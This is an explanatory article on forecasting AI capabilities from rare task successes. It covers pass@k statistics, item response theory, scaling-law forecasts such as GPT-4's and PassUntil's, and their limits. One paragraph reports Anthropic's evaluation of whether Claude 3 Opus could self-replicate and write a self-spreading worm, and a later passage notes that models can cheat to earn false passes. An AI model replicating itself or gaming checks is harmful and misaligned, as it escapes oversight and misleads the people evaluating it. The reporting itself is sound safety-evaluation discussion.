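# Forecasting AI from rare successes: the pass-rate heuristic and its limits

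## What the heuristic claims and how pass rates work

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text piece by piece and choose each piece partly by chance. A model given the same programming problem ten times may therefore write ten different programs, of which perhaps one works. The model's pass rate on a task is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. What counts as success depends on a checker, which may be a suite of software tests, an answer key, a program that verifies proofs, or a person.

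The pass-rate heuristic is the rule of thumb that if a current model succeeds at a task in a small share of its attempts, a later model will probably succeed in most of its attempts. The name is a working label, since no standard term exists. The later model may be a new release or the same model after further training. The heuristic is appealing because forecasters can look for rare successes today by running a model many times. The usual alternative is to extrapolate the trend in past scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models.

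Greg Burnham states a weaker version of the idea in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), an analysis of a hard mathematics benchmark by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. He argues that future models are more likely to solve a problem reliably if current ones can at least sometimes come up with the ideas it requires. This compares a problem that some model has solved once with a problem that no model has solved, so it can be true even if many of the once-solved problems stay at a pass rate of a few per cent for years. The heuristic makes the stronger claim that the later pass rate will be above one half.

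Three claims are easy to confuse here. The weakest is that the same model will eventually succeed if given more attempts, which follows from arithmetic if its pass rate is above zero and the attempts are independent. The second is that a later model will succeed more often per attempt. This depends on what further training changes, so arithmetic alone can't establish it, and someone can consistently accept the first claim and doubt the second. Forecasters often add a third claim, about when this will happen, which also requires knowing how fast models improve and how much a given improvement helps with the task.

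A threshold on low pass rates can also be justified without a forecast. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether Claude 3 Opus could replicate itself and survive without human help. The company decided in advance that the model would cross a warning line if it passed at least half the tasks, where a pass meant succeeding in one of ten attempts. Opus failed at least three of the five tasks, one of which was to write a simple self-spreading computer worm. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* explains that such thresholds include a margin because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model could already do. That concern is about the current model, so it doesn't depend on any prediction about the next one.

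### One attempt and many

Write *p* for a model's pass rate on a task. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a pass rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. For a whole benchmark, researchers average pass@k over the tasks, so pass@1 is the ordinary single-attempt score.

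Researchers can't observe p directly, so they run the model n times on a task and count c successes. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives a biased estimate of pass@k, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. Suppose the true pass rate is one half, so that pass@2 is 75%, and the researchers make only two attempts. A quarter of the time both fail, and the formula gives 0. Half the time exactly one succeeds, and it gives 75%. In the remaining quarter both succeed, and it gives 100%. The average of these estimates is 62.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points too low.

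Chen and colleagues used a different estimator:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k of the n recorded attempts, drawn at random, include no success. In the two-attempt case the estimates become 0, 100% and 100%, and their average is 75%, as it should be.

In a more realistic example, 3 of 32 attempts succeed and k = 8. There are 10,518,300 ways to draw 8 attempts from 32, and 4,292,145 of them use only the 29 failures. The ratio is 0.41, so pass@8 is about 59%. Putting 3/32 into the simple formula gives 55%.

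As Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, the estimator works only for k up to n, so 32 attempts cannot yield an estimate of pass@1000. To estimate pass@k for larger k, they fit a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) to the spread of pass rates across a benchmark and extrapolate from that. Their method assumes that every task has a pass rate above zero, which is uncertain for a task the model has never solved. A run of 32 failures is weak evidence that the rate is zero, because a model with a true pass rate of 1% will fail all 32 attempts nearly three-quarters of the time.

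A pass rate also depends on the set-up as well as the model. For a mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and a higher setting produces more varied attempts, which help when only one has to work. Tools and limits on the length of an attempt can also matter. If a new model is tested with a better set-up, part of any rise in the pass rate may come from the set-up.

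Pass@k assumes a checker that can identify a successful attempt, but users often have none. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of lacking one with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of their problems in a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose an attempt, and 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. The model's peak performance over many attempts was therefore about double its typical performance in a single attempt, but most of that gain was lost without the tests.

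This is why some people dislike pass@k. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a sceptical essay from 2026, contrasts it with pass^k, the probability that *all* k attempts succeed. A model with a pass rate of 80% has a pass@4 of 99.8% and a pass^4 of 41%, and a bank that wants to automate its customer service cares about pass^4. Brooker (2026) thinks pass@k should be used rarely and justified each time, though he allows that it makes sense for simple tasks with reliable checkers and no human waiting for the answer. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, does find pass@8 useful, as a test of whether a correct line of reasoning exists anywhere among the outputs a model is likely to produce.

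The second use seems right for forecasting. A forecaster doesn't need today's model to do the job, so it hardly matters that the model would fail four times in five. But the critics are right that a high pass@k is no evidence of reliability, meaning consistent success over repeated attempts and small variations of a task. *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that reliability rises more slowly than capability, though it concedes that nobody can predict reliability's course with real confidence. If the essay is right, forecasts based on the heuristic could still get the direction of progress right but be badly wrong about the date.

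### What an average leaves out

A model can score 10% in a single attempt on two benchmarks for different reasons. If every task on the first has a pass rate of 10%, the model will solve about 97% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). If the model always solves a tenth of the tasks on the second and never solves the rest, its pass@32 is 10%, and so is its pass@1000.

The forecasts differ just as much. If the model occasionally solves each task, the heuristic implies that a later model will solve most of the benchmark. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, there are no rare successes to reason from, so the heuristic gives no forecast, which is different from forecasting no improvement. Both cases have a pass@1 of 10%, so pass@1 alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Many other distributions fall between these two. If the pass rates were spread evenly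 from 0 to 20%, for instance, pass@1 would again be 10% and pass@32 would be 85%.

Real benchmarks mix problems with very different pass rates. HumanEval, the set of 164 short programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex, includes one problem with a pass rate of 0.9, one with 0.17 and one with 0.005. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the set with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had a pass rate of 28.8%, a hundred samples would have solved essentially all of them. The unsolved 30% must therefore have very low pass rates, or rates of zero. The problem at 0.005, for example, has only a 39% chance of being solved in a hundred attempts.

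*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out how such a mixture affects the average. On any single problem, the probability that every attempt so far has failed shrinks exponentially as attempts accumulate. The benchmark average's shortfall shrinks only as a power law, with −log(pass@k) roughly equal to a·k^(−b) for some constants a and b. Tests of Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 competition mathematics problems confirmed the exponential pattern for individual problems. The average improves slowly because of a tail of problems with tiny pass rates, which remain unsolved after the model has solved the easier ones.

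They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the number of problems with pass rate p varies as p^(b−1) for p near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. If pass rates are spread evenly all the way down to zero, b is 1, and doubling the attempts roughly halves what is left to solve. A smaller b means that more problems have pass rates near zero and progress is slower. Within the same benchmark, "a small share of attempts" can therefore mean anything from one in ten to one in a million, and one forecast is unlikely to suit all of these.

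### A model in which the heuristic holds

How much a rare success should tell a forecaster depends on what happens to pass rates when models improve. The simplest account comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. Its most basic version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty d, and *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) applies it to language models in this form:

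p = σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability θ equals difficulty d, the pass rate p is 50%. The odds of passing, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ−d), so if ability rises by Δ, the odds on every task, easy or hard, grow by the same factor, e^Δ.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of models multiplies the odds of success on each task by 100. A task with a 1% pass rate has odds of 1 to 99, so the gain makes the odds about even and raises the pass rate to about 50%. A task with a 0.01% pass rate has odds of 1 to 9,999, so the same gain raises its pass rate to only about 1%.

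| Pass rate today | Odds today | After a tenfold gain in odds | After a hundredfold gain in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 0.1% | 1% |

Here the heuristic holds only for tasks that one generation's gain would bring to at least even odds. The difference between a rare success and a very rare one also matters a great deal, but it is hard to measure. Ten attempts at either the 1% task or the 0.01% task will usually produce no successes.

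*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) helps show what size of gain is realistic. It fitted a close relative of the Rasch model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. In this version, an AI model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope specific to the benchmark. The paper found that the best AI models had been gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that multiplies the odds by 1.7 a year, so a hundredfold gain would take more than eight years. With a slope of 4, the odds grow ninefold a year, and a hundredfold gain takes just over two years.

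Epoch AI publishes such curves for many benchmarks, and they range from steep to shallow. So a forecaster who knows today's pass rate exactly still needs the slope to predict a date. Each slope describes a whole benchmark rather than a single task. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a shallow curve even if each task goes from failure to success abruptly.

The calculation assumes that ability rises evenly across tasks. One way to relax this assumption is to give each task a multiplier, called its discrimination, for how strongly it responds to ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this two-parameter version. If an improvement multiplies the odds of success by a hundred on a task with discrimination 1, it multiplies them by ten where the discrimination is ½ and by ten thousand where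 it is 2. A pass rate of 1% would then rise to 9% on the task with discrimination ½ and to 99% on the task with discrimination 2.

Even that version ranks all models in a single order, with the abler model more likely to succeed at everything, and real models don't fit such a ranking. Luo and colleagues describe two models whose totals differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one does better on questions about adjective order and the other on logical deduction. Some of the unevenness they found across 1,348 models seems to have little to do with skill. It varies with which answer is correct, such as "Yes" or "No", and in a separate comparison it depended on how the evaluators scored the answers.

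Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity. Claude models did better than the researchers' fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* likewise found one large component that runs through all the scores and a much smaller one associated with being good at agentic work and bad at vision and mathematics. Correlations between benchmarks support the large component. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, which covers 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, and it falls only to 0.68 when the two come from different subject categories.

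That is decent but loose support for the assumption. Correlations like these compare weak models with strong ones, so they would be high even if particular tasks lagged for several generations. A forecaster wants to know how much the next model will improve on a particular task. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post, found that recent improvement on a task did not predict this. The post concerns gains in scores, so it does not refute a rule about pass rates, but it does suggest that ability improves less smoothly than the logistic curve implies.

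A model can also pass by luck. If it guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options, it is right a quarter of the time. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) includes a three-parameter version of the theory for such cases, p = c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − d)), where a is the discrimination and c is the pass rate that even the weakest model reaches. Lucky guesses are false passes, because the checker marks them correct although the model did not do the task. A flawed test suite or a model that cheats can also produce false passes. They are no evidence of how the next generation will perform, and when true successes are rare, a few false ones can easily outnumber them. Epoch AI therefore applies Burnham's reasoning only to benchmarks on which random guessing scores close to zero.

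### Tasks with many steps

The Rasch model treats a task as a single unit, but many tasks are sequences of steps in which any mistake spoils the result. If a task has n steps and an AI model does each correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the pass rate is q^n. With 20 steps, the pass rate is about one in a million at q = 0.5, 12% at q = 0.9, and 82% at q = 0.99.

The way chances of success compound across steps makes rare successes look like both stronger and weaker evidence. Burnham uses compounding to explain why a problem may be within reach even though nobody has seen a model solve it. If a problem has ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, the model needs about 709 attempts to have a 50% chance of solving the problem at least once, and few researchers make that many.

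Moving from q = 0.5 to q = 0.99 multiplies the odds of success on each *step* by roughly 100, which raises the pass rate on the 20-step task from one in a million to 82%. If the same hundredfold gain applies to the odds on the whole task, as in the Rasch model, the pass rate rises from one in a million to only one in ten thousand. The two forecasts differ by a factor of several thousand. If hard tasks are mostly long chains of moderately hard steps, the heuristic underestimates progress, and tasks with no recorded success may become routine within a generation.

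Pass rates rise more slowly as they approach 100%. To raise its pass rate on the 20-step task from 82% to 99%, a model has to cut its error rate per step from 1% to 0.05%, a twentyfold reduction. A model with a 1% error rate per step completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

No real task is quite like this. Steps vary in difficulty, a model can sometimes notice a mistake and go back, and an early error can make later ones more likely. The worst case for the forecaster is a task with nineteen trivial steps and one that needs an idea the model almost never has. Its pass rate may also be one in a million, and a hundredfold gain in the odds on the hard step raises it only to one in ten thousand. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives an account closer to this case. It represents the model and the task each by a batch of random numbers, and the model succeeds if its largest number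 exceeds the task's largest. With batches of size M and T, the probability of success is M/(M + T), which is the logistic curve again, with log M as ability and log T as difficulty. In this account, the model fails at the single hardest moment rather than through the accumulation of small risks that the compounding account describes.

You can't tell from a pass rate alone which picture fits a given task, but you sometimes can from partial results. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to twelve models released over three years. When the attempts were scored as pass or fail, the ability seemed to appear suddenly, but measuring how much of the work each model got right showed a steady trend, visible years earlier. This is only one task, but failed attempts that get further with each generation suggest a chain whose steps are improving,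 while failed attempts that all stop at the same place suggest a single obstacle.

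## GPT-4 and PassUntil: predicting large models from rare successes in small ones

The pass-rate heuristic is most likely to work when the later model differs from the earlier one only in scale. AI developers create this situation deliberately. Before paying for a large training run, they train a series of small models the same way, measure how performance improves with size, and extrapolate. They have long forecast the loss this way. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and it falls smoothly as the amount of computation used in training (the training compute) grows. Forecasting how often a model will succeed at a task is harder. Two projects from 2023 tried to do it from rare successes.

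### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of how GPT-4 would perform on HumanEval, the programming problems first used to test Codex. The company extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it registered the predictions before GPT-4's training had finished. The law it fitted was

−E[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

Here C is the training compute, E is an average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the small models. This k is not the number of attempts in pass@k. The left-hand side is zero for a model that always succeeds, and it grows as successes become rarer. Multiplying compute by a given factor always shrinks the left-hand side by the same proportion.

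Suppose that k is 0.2, that the law holds for single problems, and that compute rises a thousandfold. Since 1000^(−0.2) is about 0.25, the logarithm of the pass rate shrinks to about a quarter of its size, so the new pass rate is roughly the fourth root of the old one. A pass rate of 1% becomes 31%, and one of 0.001% becomes 5.5%.

These numbers show larger gains for very rare successes than the odds calculation in the previous section does. Going from 1% to 31% multiplies the odds by about 45, while going from 0.001% to 5.5% multiplies them by almost 6,000. The last column of the table shows the result if the odds on every task rose 45-fold instead.

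| Pass rate of the small model | Power law, 10 times the compute | Power law, 1,000 times the compute | Odds rise 45-fold on every task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 23% | 56% | 83% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 18% | 4% |
| 0.001% | 0.07% | 5.5% | 0.05% |

Even so, the power law only partly supports the heuristic. With these constants, a thousandfold increase in compute raises a task's pass rate above 50% only if the rate starts above about 6%. For a tenfold increase, it must start above about a third.

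To test the law, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest bucket, the only one the company plotted, was very accurate. OpenAI described the predictions for the other five as almost as good. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI gave no reason, but a few problems may have had ambiguous wording or faulty tests, which would hold GPT-4 below the prediction because the law assumes that a good enough model can reach 100%.

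For the heuristic, the choice of problems matters more than the forecast's accuracy. OpenAI fitted the law only to problems that every model in the series had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because it could not estimate the pass rate on the others. It hypothesised that the law holds for all of HumanEval, but the forecast supports only the narrower claim that pass rates grow predictably on problems where even the weakest model sometimes succeeds. This claim applies to groups of problems, because performance on individual problems occasionally got worse as models grew.

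The forecast is also hard to check. OpenAI published neither numerical errors for the six buckets nor the amount of compute that GPT-4 took.

### Measuring success rates near one in 100,000

Ordinary testing can't tell a pass rate of 0.001% from zero. Several small models may therefore all score zero on a task before a larger one suddenly seems able to do it. Researchers call this an emergent ability. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), the most widely used definition requires that small models lack the ability, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Some researchers think the jumps are real, while others attribute them to how the tests are scored.

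In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) suspected that tests were missing small models' rare successes. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it has succeeded r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Harder problems therefore get more attempts. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 10,000 attempts on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks, which let them detect pass rates of around 1 in 100,000. With r = 1, the estimate is rough and too high on average. If the true rate is 1%, the average value of 1/K is 4.7%, because a lucky first attempt counts as a pass rate of 100%.

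They also offered a reason for the power law. A model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), so its probability of writing a particular correct answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens. Taking −log turns that product into a sum of losses, one per token. If each of these losses shrinks as the same power of model size N, the sum does too, and

pass rate = exp(−c·N^(−a))

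where c and a are constants for the problem. This is OpenAI's law for a single problem, with size in place of compute. It is also the compounding of steps from the previous section, with tokens as the steps, and this explains why rare successes gain so much more here than under the Rasch model. The derivation assumes that one correct answer is far likelier than the others, that a strong enough model would always succeed, and that all tokens improve at the same speed. Programming tasks don't fit this neatly, since many different programs can solve the same problem.

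Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and text. The models in each series had between 0.03 billion and 2.4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They fitted curves to the results from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the pass rate of the largest model. They tested the models on HumanEval and on two tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. In Date Understanding, the model has to reason about dates, and in Emoji Movie, it has to name the film that a string of emojis describes.

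| Task | Models | Forecast | Actual | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% figure in the abstract is the best of the four and is probably partly due to luck. The researchers made these forecasts by fitting a separate curve to each problem, also using the loss on the correct answer where there were too few successes. When they fitted a single curve to the benchmark average instead, the first forecast was 6.55%, about 9% too high. Fitting each problem separately was more accurate in three of the four cases and less accurate on Emoji Movie.

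This was also a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's. Hu and colleagues trained bigger models on proportionally more text, so going from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters raised compute about 2.5-fold. Pass rates rose roughly as predicted, but the largest model still failed at least 94% of the time on all of these tasks, so the experiment is better evidence for the power law than for the heuristic.

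The pattern the heuristic describes is clearer on individual problems. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate was 0.4% for the smallest model and 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had about 1,800 times the compute. On a harder problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three had pass rates of 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.8%. A forecaster who had tested only the smallest model would have seen rare successes on the first problem and correctly expected them to become common, but would have had no successes to extrapolate from on the second. Between the first and last non-zero pass rates, performance on the harder problem improved about as fast as in the worked example above, with an exponent of about 0.2 in compute.

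### Why guessable tasks had to go

PassUntil works only on tasks where random guessing almost never succeeds. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses would hide an improvement in the pass rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, so Hu and colleagues left those questions out.

The researchers found that guessing could also spoil tasks with open-ended answers. In Emoji Movie, the checker looked for the film's name anywhere in the model's output, and some films have names like "It", so a model could pass by writing an ordinary sentence. They removed 9 of the 50 questions for this reason. They also removed 3 of the 50 questions in Date Understanding because the model could copy the answer from the question.

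Small models had measurable pass rates on the removed film questions, but the rates showed no clear relation to model size. Anyone who applied the heuristic to these successes would have predicted an improvement that did not happen. At a pass rate of one in 100,000, a forecaster needs to read the successful attempts before counting them.

### Tasks that improved faster than the law

If the power law holds, a plot of log(−log(pass rate)) against the logarithm of model size should be a straight line. Hu and colleagues checked this on eight more BIG-bench tasks, designed to test whether a model can pick up an unfamiliar pattern from a few examples. In one, the model must rewrite dates such as 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight, the line bent downwards, meaning that pass rates increasingly outpaced the law as models grew, which the researchers called accelerated emergence. On the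 other three, the smallest models failed 100,000 times in a row on every question, which left too few points to judge.

The researchers first considered multi-step reasoning, which others had proposed as a cause of sudden jumps, but it predicts the opposite. If each step follows the power law at its own speed, the easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the slowest step limits the whole task. The researchers proved that the line bends upwards in this case, which means slower progress than the law predicts. The previous section's task with one step that was slow to improve is an extreme example.

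Hu and colleagues proposed instead that a model contains several mechanisms ("circuits") that can each solve the task. A crude mechanism may do best in small models, while one that improves faster with size does best in large models. If the best mechanism at each size determines the pass rate, the line bends downwards as observed. A curve built from two such mechanisms did fit the data better than the plain law. That isn't strong evidence, because a curve with more adjustable constants usually fits better, and each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues call their validation of the idea superficial and say they fitted the pass rates on these tasks but did not predict them.

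If accelerated emergence is common, successes will tend to become common sooner than forecasts from rare successes predict. The heuristic would still hold, since it concerns only whether successes become common, not when. But someone who used the fitted law to estimate how long a dangerous ability would stay rare could badly overestimate that time.

### Which measurements predict pass rates

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested the approach on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level), with 128 problems from each. They used the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tried to predict pass@k for the most expensive one from cheaper ones. They compared three predictors:

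- training compute;
- the number of parameters and the amount of training text, as separate quantities;
- the likelihood that the model assigns to a reference solution, meaning a correct worked answer supplied with the benchmark.

They repeated each fit without the models that used the most compute, to see how far back they could go before the fitted constants changed. On GSM8K, the constants for the first two predictors were stable only over the last 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of compute (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), while those for the reference solutions were stable over about five. This looks like a big advantage for reference solutions, and it would be convenient, since a forecaster can measure the likelihood of a reference solution even if the model has never solved the problem.

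But all three predictors were about equally accurate on the largest model, so the stability did not improve the forecasts. The advantage in stability also disappeared on MATH, where the exponent for reference solutions was stable over only two orders of magnitude and the exponent for compute over three. Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why the two benchmarks differ.

On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable for one attempt or 100 when the fit included a model within about two orders of magnitude of the target. The error in −log(pass@k) then levelled off at about 10%. If the true pass rate is 3%, that error means a forecast between roughly 2% and 4%, which is accurate enough for most purposes. Forecasts of success in 10,000 attempts needed a model within about 1.5 orders of magnitude of the target.

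OpenAI had extrapolated over three orders of magnitude. This may have worked because it first sorted the problems by difficulty, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not do. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance provide some evidence on this in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*. They used eight small models to predict the performance of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks. Extrapolating pass rates as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but without sorting the problems by difficulty, gave an average error of 5.0 percentage points. The error fell to 1.55 points when they grouped problems whose pass rates had risen in similar ways across the small models and extrapolated each group separately.

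Grouping helps because the power law describes the average of the *logarithms* of the pass rates, while a benchmark score is the average of the pass rates themselves. If one problem has a pass rate of 10% and another 0.1%, the score is about 5%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a pass rate gives 1%. When all the problems in a group have similar pass rates, the two averages nearly agree.

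The 1.55-point error makes the method look a little better than it is, because Xu and colleagues also used results from another developer's existing 72-billion-parameter model to convert forecasts for the predictable problems into forecasts for whole benchmarks. A simpler version without that conversion missed by 2.24 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult selection from BIG-bench, only about 53% of the problems counted as predictable. Like OpenAI, the researchers excluded from the extrapolation any problem that no small model had solved in 100 attempts. They noted that a larger model might well solve such a problem, but they had no way to estimate when.

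Forecasters can sometimes ignore rare successes. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a power law directly to −log(accuracy) on 12 benchmarks, without tracking individual problems. They used only models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. On HumanEval the relative error was 5.1%. A forecaster extrapolating over a short range can therefore do well by waiting until successes are no longer rare, and rare successes are useful mainly when the forecast has to come earlier.

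### Whether recent improvement predicts the next

These results seem to conflict with *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, the 2022 post that found no relation between a task's recent improvement and its next one. Its author, Alyssa Vance, used published results for large models from Google and DeepMind. For example, the BIG-bench tasks that improved most between a small version of DeepMind's Gopher and the 7-billion-parameter version were not the ones that improved most between that version and the 280-billion-parameter one. The same was true of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. For Google's PaLM, improvement from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained about 4% of the variation in improvement from 62 to 540 billion.

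Vance was predicting later gains from earlier gains, which explains most of the conflict. Take three tasks that follow the power law perfectly, with the constants of the earlier example and starting pass rates of 10%, 1% and 0.001%. After a thousandfold rise in compute, they gain 46, 30 and 5 percentage points. After another, they gain 30, 43 and 43. The task that improved most in the first round improves least in the second, and the one that improved least in the first ties for the largest gain. A forecaster who knew the starting pass rates and the law could have predicted all of these gains. Several commenters on the post made a similar point about S-shaped curves, where a task may be on the steep part at one step and the flat part at the next.

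Two other complaints from the comments are also reasonable. The small models were close to guessing on MMLU, so their differences from task to task were mostly noise. And the gap between 7 and 280 billion parameters is so wide that all the improvement on a task can happen between those sizes, where it isn't observed.

Vance replied to some of these objections. She argued that pure noise should produce a negative correlation, because a task that did unusually well by luck will tend to fall back, and she found a correlation near zero. She also repeated the Gopher analysis with log-odds in place of percentages and still found nothing. That second result is harder to dismiss, because the gains in log-odds are positively related in the three-task example, and real tasks that behaved the same way should have shown some correlation. A commenter did find a closer relationship in Gopher's results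 after converting scores to log-error, though Vance suspected that this was noise among the smaller models. Tasks don't seem to improve at steady individual speeds that someone can estimate from two or three coarse scores.

Predicting the level of performance is much easier. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on 56,143 BIG-bench results to predict results it had not seen. It explained more than 95% of the variation in scores when they withheld results at random, but 86% when they withheld whole model families and whole tasks. Larger models were harder to predict than smaller ones. These figures are weaker evidence against Vance than they seem, because much of the variation comes from some tasks being easier than others, which tells a forecaster little about how much the next model will gain. The random test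 was also generous, since the network had often seen the same model on the same task with a different number of worked examples in the prompt.

A larger worry is that many tasks may follow no simple curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or even fell as models improved. But as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, none of the 46 tasks required the model to write its own answer. PassUntil avoids tasks of this kind, and the 39% probably reflects multiple-choice scoring more than it reflects pass rates. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns the varied shapes of such curves from past models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage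 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves.

### When the method changes as well as the size

In every successful forecast in this section, the small and large models were trained with nearly the same method. New releases usually differ from earlier models in their data, design and post-training, and each of these differences can change the constants in the power law.

Training data can matter more than size. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, performance on coding and mathematics tasks stayed at chance at every level of compute they tried. Someone extrapolating from those models would have concluded that scale does nothing for programming. Model design matters too. When Xu and colleagues applied the groups they had found with ordinary models to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses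 only part of its network for each token, their average error doubled to 3.1 points. They also found that two models with the same loss could score differently on GSM8K because their training runs adjusted the step size differently, so a forecaster can't rely on loss to account for every change of method.

A fitted law can be far off once the method changes, as happened on GSM8K. The law that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to compute includes a constant for error that no amount of scaling removes. For a single attempt this constant was about 2, which implies that models like Pythia could never pass more than 14% of the time. The version that treated parameters and text separately had a constant of 3.87, which implies a ceiling of 2%. Yet GPT-3.5 had already scored 57% on GSM8K, according to OpenAI, and GPT-4 scored 92%, though the company had included some of the benchmark's training problems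 in GPT-4's data. The ceilings therefore don't apply to language models in general, and may reflect Pythia's training or just the difficulty of estimating such a constant from weak models.

The simplest way to account for a better method is to treat it as extra compute. If a new method makes a model as good as one trained with ten times the compute, the forecaster can use the larger compute figure in the scaling law. Schaeffer and colleagues do something like this for models with a poor balance between parameters and training text, which perform as if they had received less compute than they did. The adjustment works only if the change helps all tasks about equally, so it fails for changes like adding code to the training data, which greatly changes performance on some tasks but not others. Reinforcement learning can likewise raise pass rates on the tasks it targets without making the model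 larger.

Developers adopt new methods because they work, so a forecast based on size alone is more likely to be too low than too high, at least on tasks the developers care about. Forecasting is also harder for outsiders than it was for OpenAI, which had a family of small models built like GPT-4 and knew how much compute GPT-4 would get. An outsider who sees a released model succeed once in 100 attempts usually knows neither the exponent for that task nor how much compute the successor will get. The power law still gives them some reason to expect the pass rate to rise, and to rise by more than the odds calculation implies if the current rate is very low, but they can't use it to predict whether the next release will reach 5% or 50%.

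## Reinforcement learning: making rare successes common

Scaling raises pass rates as a by-product of better text prediction, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises them directly. The model attempts tasks, a checker grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers use RLVR to produce reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. RLVR provides the best causal support for the pass-rate heuristic because it works by reinforcing occasional successes.

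### How the training works

A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describes it as a loop:

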